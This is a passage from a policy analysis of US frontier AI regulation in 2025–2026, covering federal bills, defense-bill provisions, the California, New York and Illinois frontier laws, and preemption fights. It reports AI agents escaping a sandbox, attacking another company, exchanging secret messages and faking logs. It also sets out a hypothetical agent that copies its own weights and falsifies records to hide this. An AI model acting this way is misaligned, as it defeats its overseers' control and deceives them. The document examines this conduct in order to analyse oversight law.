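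On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. That is less than the White House requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on expert hires, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

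The distillation bill is less demanding. NIST would write voluntary standards for preventing foreign copying and convene companies and officials to develop standards for using AI in cyber defense. It would first have to define a distillation attack in a way that excludes the ordinary sharing of open models. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, argues for the bill mainly on cost, and told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. His Democratic co-sponsor, George Whitesides of California, supports the same text on safety grounds, saying that each month without theft is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs."

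Whitesides's point would be stronger if the bill required anyone to build safeguards in that month. Instead, it would help companies do something they already want to do for commercial reasons.

### What the defense bills put into law

The annual defense bill is formally the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA. Lawfare notes that the act for fiscal 2025 gave a statutory basis to the NSA's AI Security Center. The next one, which became law on December 18, 2025, went further:

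- Section 1533 sets up a Pentagon team to assess the AI models the department develops or buys. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, its framework is to include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The team must assess major systems by 2028, as summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).
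- Section 1534 creates a task force on isolated computing environments for AI experiments.
- Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.
- Section 6601 tells the NSA's center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

Romney's bill would have required developers to follow federal security standards for model weights. Section 6601, which passed, addresses some of the same issues but provides only guidance.

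The steering committee is the most unusual of the four. It began as a stand-alone bill, *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on July 31. The bill proposed an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, named after a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. A closely similar provision became law less than five months later under a plainer name.

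AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the provision in which Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The committee has to develop policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and forecast how American and rival systems might get there. It also has to propose guardrails that keep people making decisions where practical, and assess whether people can override an AI system.

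That last task comes close to the third danger in Biden's order, so Congress has put something like loss of control into law. But the task concerns the military's own use of AI, and a company whose model escaped during testing would have no duty under this section.

### The bill for fiscal 2027

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the 2027 defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that the House version was friendlier to industry and the Senate version was sometimes more rigid. Both versions reflected efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

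A House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8. In its title on research and testing, only one section heading mentions artificial intelligence, for a pilot program on automated tools that check the security of AI systems' data. That is a modest addition, but the research title is a poor guide to the whole bill because Congress put the previous year's frontier provisions in later titles. The text also includes the annual intelligence authorization. The House Intelligence Committee had approved its version in July with AI among the priorities, as the reporter Celeste Vance noted in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026).

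### Did security language win more support?

Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn were already backing the Senate's bill on the testing center in 2024, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute, so security language did not bring in the first Republican sponsors.

The evidence from committee votes is mixed. A Senate committee approved that bill with the old wording, and no committee vote has been reported on the rebranded version. The best result for the new wording is the House committee's unanimous vote for a center with "security" in its name. But that vote came about two months after Mythos and less than two weeks after the directive against Anthropic, so lawmakers had new reasons to support the center regardless of its name.

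Another House bill suggests that the vocabulary matters even less. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Obernolte spoke openly of "catastrophic risk" and "serious safety incidents". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

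The security approach has a clear lead only in the number of provisions enacted, and its wording may not be the cause. Every frontier provision described above that became law directs a government agency. The bills that would bind private developers have all failed or are still pending. Hawley's bill, which emphasizes foreign adversaries and classified tests, got no further than the others. Lawmakers seem to find it much easier to direct agencies such as the Pentagon than to impose requirements on companies such as OpenAI.

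Apart from Hawley and Blumenthal's, the security bills contain little about AI systems that cause harm without a hostile user. The distillation bill mainly covers foreign entities, although NIST's director could name others. The steering committee is the only body Congress has told to plan for artificial general intelligence, and its members all come from the Defense Department, so neither NIST nor the Energy Department, with its nuclear expertise, has a seat.

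### The case for the defense route, and against it

People who want federal law on frontier AI have a practical reason to go through the armed services committees, since the annual defense bill (NDAA) gets a vote every year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17. LawAI, a research group on AI law, thinks the defense bill has a key role in shaping AI policy as the military uses more AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies on the bill, and claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* to have helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations between the House and Senate.

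Civilian measures can also take this route. The December 2026 text contains a water resources act and a forestry act. A civilian rule for AI developers could pass the same way if the responsible committees agreed, but their consent is hard to get. The chip measures needed the approval of the Banking Committee's chairman, and rules for developers would probably need the Commerce Committee's approval.

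One objection is that this process hides the choices from the public. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that negotiators released their compromise on Sunday, December 7. It became law eleven days later, which left outsiders little time to read a huge bill, let alone change it.

The complaint about secrecy afterward is weaker here because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the steering committee's report, due on January 31, 2027. The White House has disclosed less about its framework for reviewing models. The Senate's bill on the testing center, which went to the Commerce Committee, has the broadest confidentiality clause of any of these bills.

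The objection about military uses is harder to answer. The same officers must plan the adoption of very advanced AI and judge its risks. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms showed that they want the capabilities. A committee inside the Pentagon may give good advice about whether a commander can override an AI system, but it is less likely to recommend that the military not use one.

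## State transparency laws for frontier developers

Three states have imposed duties on private developers of frontier models that Congress has not imposed. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Only California's law is in force so far. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Other states copied it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. New York's legislature passed the first version of its law in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic finished Mythos,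 so the states did not start legislating because of that model.

### Which developers and which dangers

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's revoked order. Developers must count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose gross revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

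Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking those fines.

The signed California text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The model must do one of these things:

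- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These are close to the three dangers in Biden's order. The federal review order of June 2026 names only cyberattacks, but three states have now put loss of control into law. The Illinois bill had Republican sponsors in both chambers and passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. This is good evidence for the relocation account, at least for the range of risks.

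The definition is narrow in other ways. An attack in which a hacker directs a model at every step would fall outside the second category, because a person is overseeing it. Such attacks are much of what worried officials about Mythos. Harm spread over a thousand separate frauds would not count either, however large the total.

### What developers must publish

A large developer has to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. It covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, how it responds, whether it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and no state official has to approve them. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

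When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part. The system cards that companies already publish with new models can serve as this report. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

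Under a less noticed requirement, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are normally due every three months and can cover models that have not been released. No federal rule requires them, although agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face.

### Where the three laws differ

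The table compares the California law with the amended New York act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
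| Covered models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
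| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No provision in the act | Protects the same staff; also extends the state's general whistleblower law |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
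| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

New York's registration rule bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state cannot refuse it because a model is dangerous, so the rule is weaker than a licensing requirement. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day on top of other penalties.

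New York's more important addition is the office that receives the statements. Large developers pay its costs, and it can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's emergency office has no comparable general power. If New York's officials decide that incident reports contain too little information, they can ask for more without new legislation.

The whistleblower clauses in California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. In California, once an employee shows that a protected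 disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

An engineer on another team who came across the same problem would lack these protections and have to rely on general whistleblower law. This limit is strange, because the people who notice an AI agent misbehaving may well be those using it for ordinary work.

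### One incident in three states

Suppose a company with $5 billion in annual revenue has trained a model above the computation threshold and operates in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that an AI agent doing routine coding has falsified its activity logs to hide that it had copied its own weights to a server outside the company, but nobody is hurt.

The laws define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death after a loss of control. The fourth, which applies here, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers agree that morning that the case qualifies.

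- **New York:** The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, to tell the office in the Department of Financial Services.
- **Illinois:** It has the same deadline but must tell both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **California:** It has until March 16 to tell the Office of Emergency Services.

The report can be short. It gives the date, explains why the incident qualifies and describes what happened in plain language. If the company finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

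If the company told nobody, the attorney general in each of the three states could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum total of $3 million is a little over five hours of this company's revenue. A public statement that all its models had stayed under control would be a separate violation. Someone on the safety team could also report the incident, with legal protection, to the attorney general in California or Illinois.

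Even if the company did report the incident, the public might not hear about it. All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the states' annual summaries will be anonymized.

### What legislators removed, and what Illinois put back

The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. SB 53 omits SB 1047's liability for critical harms, its annual audits, and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

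Legislators also weakened SB 53 before it reached Newsom's desk. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee shows that in July 2025 the bill protected contractors as well as employees and let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation. The signed law's whistleblower section no longer covers contractors, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The law also omits an auditing clause from an earlier draft. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he criticizes the late amendments that narrowed who could claim protection.

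The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a stronger provision, later removed, that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and the amendment containing them became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions. The 72-hour deadline is one of them, since the *Guide to the RAISE Act* includes it in its description of the earlier version.

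The original bill would have let the attorney general argue in court that a release was too dangerous, but under the amended law the attorney general would have to show that the company broke its own framework, misled people or failed to make a required filing. A company that honestly reported an alarming test result could still release the model if its framework allowed it.

Illinois reversed part of this trend by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30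 days of receiving it.

Cooley (2026), a law firm, rightly sees the audit as part of a shift from companies reporting on their own compliance to independent verification. However, the auditor checks whether a company follows the law's publication and safety framework rules, not whether its models are safe. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The audit would be most useful against a company that does much less than it promises.

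### California's first year

The first serious test of SB 53 was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and the state said the law did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law does not require AI companies to report every breach.

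According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's text seems less clear. The fourth kind of incident it defines requires no injury, and the exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Outside investigators found that the agents had also left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception that nobody had tried to elicit.

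The state could argue that none of this showed a materially increased risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it may be right. But that reading leaves much to the judgment of the company that has to decide whether to report. It also means that a swarm of AI agents can break out of a test and attack another business without clearly triggering the country's first law on the subject.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed cases in which AI systems gained unauthorized access to outside organizations, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

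Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders have few ways to find out how many incidents companies have reported. The state's first summary is due after January 1, 2027, and will combine cases without naming companies.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report it, the law required the company to follow its own framework, which must address the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Bonta could therefore ask whether OpenAI did what it had promised. He could also go further than the outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to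 examine how effective its safeguards were.

New York has been building an enforcement system before its law takes effect. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in late September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and registration opened on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). One full-time employee is a small staff for an office that will oversee some of the richest companies in the world, but its power to charge those companies for its costs should help.

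### Are the promises enforceable?

Critics often say that these laws only require companies to describe what they already do. The legislators partly concede this in the findings of SB 53, which say that the major developers had already voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice. If so, the law changed little for a company that had a framework.

In California, a developer that ignores its own published framework now risks a lawsuit, whereas before 2026 it risked bad publicity. It also cannot quietly drop the framework when a competitor gets ahead. The legal duty matters most for companies that would otherwise publish nothing. According to the findings, not all developers were reporting consistently.

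The reply is correct about the law, but there are reasons to doubt how much the law will achieve. Penalizing companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to break. Companies can also change their promises. KQED cites a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 allows such a change if the company publishes it with a justification.

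Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough." Illinois's audits will address the verification problem from 2028, but they won't stop developers from making vague commitments or weakening them later.

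The maximum fines are small enough that a company might choose to pay them rather than comply. They matter more because they allow an attorney general to bring a case to court, where embarrassing documents could come out. It is reasonable to read the statutes as making the promises enforceable, but that reading will remain largely untested until an attorney general wins such a case.

By the autumn of 2026, even some former opponents wanted stronger rules. In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. That month he also issued an order that revived the idea of a "kill switch", which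 had been part of SB 1047 when he vetoed it in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and AI agents that worked together to defeat security protocols.

The recommendations that followed on November 18 go well beyond transparency. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. State standards would address the problem of vague promises, because companies would no longer write all the terms themselves.

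Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so these decisions will fall largely to his successor and the legislature. Hochul has also said New York could require a kill switch. If either state adopts one, it will restore the part of SB 1047 that legislators everywhere have avoided since the veto.

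## Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single clause in a federal statute. Since the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026, none of these attempts had displaced any of the three laws, but the later proposals are harder to dismiss because they included federal safety rules in exchange.

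### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by writing that states may not regulate a subject. A court can also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress never mentioned the states. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress.

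An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct government lawyers to sue a state, or direct officials to attach conditions to grants where Congress has left them that discretion. The state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this point against the White House in late 2025. He wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

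Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, so a court would find little federal law that SB 53 could conflict with. A serious attempt to override the state laws therefore has to go through Congress.

### The moratorium and the defense bill

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget package. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, while exempting laws that made AI easier to deploy. The moratorium's backers cut it to five years in search of a compromise, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

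The moratorium included no federal safety rules. If it had passed, it would probably have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law, and the relocation account would have proved wrong almost immediately.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, interprets the 99–1 vote as a clear rejection of the ban. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, blamed its failure on bad drafting and procedure. It said senators had twisted the text to fit budget-bill rules, and vague wording from Senator Ted Cruz's team made it broader than they had publicly claimed. The second explanation fits later events better, because by November Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried to add it to that year's defense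 bill, which became law in December without it.

### The December order and the March recommendations

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, according to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*. States with such laws would lose access to the funds not needed for building networks under BEAD, a federal program that pays for high-speed internet.

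The order did not deter the three states with frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. The order could still make a state law expensive to keep, and a small state might well give in.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress nonbinding recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The White House wanted states to stop regulating frontier AI development but proposed little to replace their rules, so the recommendations offered little more on severe risks than the moratorium had.

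### A federal version of the state rules

Two proposals in June 2026 changed the debate. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on June 2. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act. Both proposals would write the core of the state laws into federal law and bar states from regulating the same issues.

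OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that states try out rules that Congress then adopts. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week.

The table compares the state laws with the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

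| | State laws | Great American AI Act draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | Required; companies set their own terms | Required; Commerce Department could set minimum quality | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Within 15 days | Required for deployed models; no deadline proposed |
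| Independent audits | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Every six months, by federally licensed auditors | Yearly |
| Whistleblowers | California and Illinois protect certain safety staff who report dangers or violations | Protects all staff and contractors, but only for reporting violations of federal law | Protects reports of severe risks and of violations |
| Developer registration | New York and Illinois | None | Not among the listed duties |
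| Government testing before release | None | Voluntary | Mandatory for the most capable models; no power to block release |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | No figure proposed |
| Bar on state rules | Not applicable | Three years | No end date proposed |

The draft's biggest improvement on the state laws is its audits. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the federal ones would also judge whether a company's safety framework was good enough. CAISI would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that Illinois cannot run a program this complex. Developers there will pick and pay their auditors, who may compete to cause the least trouble. Only the distant threat of a lawsuit would discourage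 them from doing so.

The draft removes most of that threat by making a licensed auditor immune from suits over a catastrophe unless it committed willful misconduct. Almost the only check on auditors would be CAISI's willingness to revoke their licenses. The standard is also less strict than it first appears, because a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects to cure cancer could argue that about almost any model. According to Bullock, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files might not have to act on what the auditor found.

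The draft would weaken incident reporting in some ways and strengthen it in others. New York and Illinois would lose their shorter deadline, and the draft omits the state category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. But it covers loss of control, theft of a model's weights and the failure of safeguards, even if no one is hurt. It would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which California officials said fell below their law's threshold. OpenAI's blueprint would require reports on incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, that excludes agents the company is still testing, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face the next month.

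The draft's fines would also apply to any frontier developer with revenue above $50 million, while the state fines apply only to those above $500 million. A company with revenue below $50 million would have no duties under the draft's transparency rules, even if it had trained a frontier model. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no product to sell could be exempt.

The draft's whistleblower provisions protect more people but cover fewer disclosures. They would not protect an engineer who reported a grave danger that involved no violation of federal law. Bullock considers this a serious defect because legal development could still endanger the public. He reports that Trahan's office was open to fixing both this and the weak enforcement of audits.

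OpenAI's proposal goes further on testing than the House draft or any of the state laws. It would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once the center had enough staff and expertise. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. At its present size, CAISI could easily miss most of its deadlines, so the proposal would be much more useful if Congress also funded the center, as OpenAI urges. The House draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years.

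### What states could no longer regulate

The draft would bar any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what happens before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products, and their general laws and common-law remedies would survive. Although the bill would also turn the states' safety rules into federal law, it justifies the bar by calling AI development a matter of "national economic significance and international competitiveness".

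*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, also says the draft could override all three frontier laws.

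Nobody can say with confidence how much else it would reach. Bullock notes that the phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so courts would have no close precedent. Development is also hard to separate from deployment. A rule about what chatbots may say to children looks like a rule on deployment, but the company may have to retrain its model to comply.

The bar would block some of what Newsom proposed in November 2026. California could probably still order a company to shut down a model already on sale, but it could not require independent testing during training or limit how companies use AI internally to design its successors. These are the stages at which loss of control has already caused trouble.

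State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports and sue under the federal law, so the rules could still be enforced if the Justice Department did not act. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause the state's case, and a binding federal resolution could end it.

### Votes, lawsuits and funding by December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the narrower bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. It went to two House committees in July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar new state obligations on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This is much closer to the exchange Bullock wanted, in which states give up only the kinds of rules that Congress replaces.

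Trahan went further on November 19. In her summary of the bill, she called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would remain in force if it protected people more than the federal law did.

The court fight has been over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and had little to do with frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have helped the administration get much of what it wanted without a judge accepting its legal theory, though Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the act.

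On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement in which it argues that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no such power. A policy statement does not bind courts, so it would mainly serve as an argument in later cases.

Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the year's preemption efforts links only one state law, Colorado's, to a lawsuit, and names no state that has lost broadband money. The account is short, and a challenge to one of the frontier laws cannot be ruled out without searching court dockets and grant records. But California's law was in force and New York had opened its registration system, which suggests that the December order had not changed much for frontier developers.

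### A national standard or a weaker one

Supporters of a single standard mostly argue that consistent rules help companies innovate, as American Action Forum does in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That argument is weak for the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and apply to a handful of very rich companies. It will become stronger if states adopt different testing standards or kill-switch requirements.

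Bullock makes a better case on safety grounds. He argues that if AI becomes dangerous enough to need serious regulation, only the federal government will have the expertise and authority to regulate it, and it cannot build that capacity in a few months. He says federal rules could also deal with empty disclosures, such as the cursory, general framework xAI publishes to comply with SB 53. The Commerce Department could demand more than that, which California cannot do in practice.

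The draft relies on the Commerce Department, which may not want the role. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little public concern about AI safety, and the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Under the draft, officials could write weak rules while state laws were preempted. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the states' minimum would become a national maximum. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft as inadequate.

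The three-year limit reduces this danger, but it also weakens the claim that federal law would make the rules durable, because the draft's audit program and CAISI's new legal basis would expire on the same day as the bar on state laws. States could probably then enforce their old laws again, since preemption suspends a statute without repealing it. But three years is a long time in this field. Three years before the draft came out, Biden had not yet signed his executive order on AI.

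Bullock concludes that the draft contains the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it bars too much state law. That seems right. OpenAI's version has stronger testing, but it has no end date, so if the federal law failed, states would have to persuade Congress to act before they could repair it.

A federal floor would avoid most of these problems, but it would not give companies the uniformity that makes preemption attractive to them. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that the chances of a floor improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress for the term beginning in January. Trump could still veto it. Someone would also have to decide which state laws were more protective than the floor. New York's 72-hour deadline is plainly more protective than a 15-day one. Courts would have to decide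 about California's whistleblower rule, which protects fewer employees than the June draft but covers more of what they might report.

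## The International AI Safety Report without full US backing

Britain pays for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of scientific evidence led by a Canadian computer scientist, so Congress cannot override it as it could the state laws. The second edition came out in February 2026 with "safety" still in its title, but the United States declined to back it.

### How the report is made

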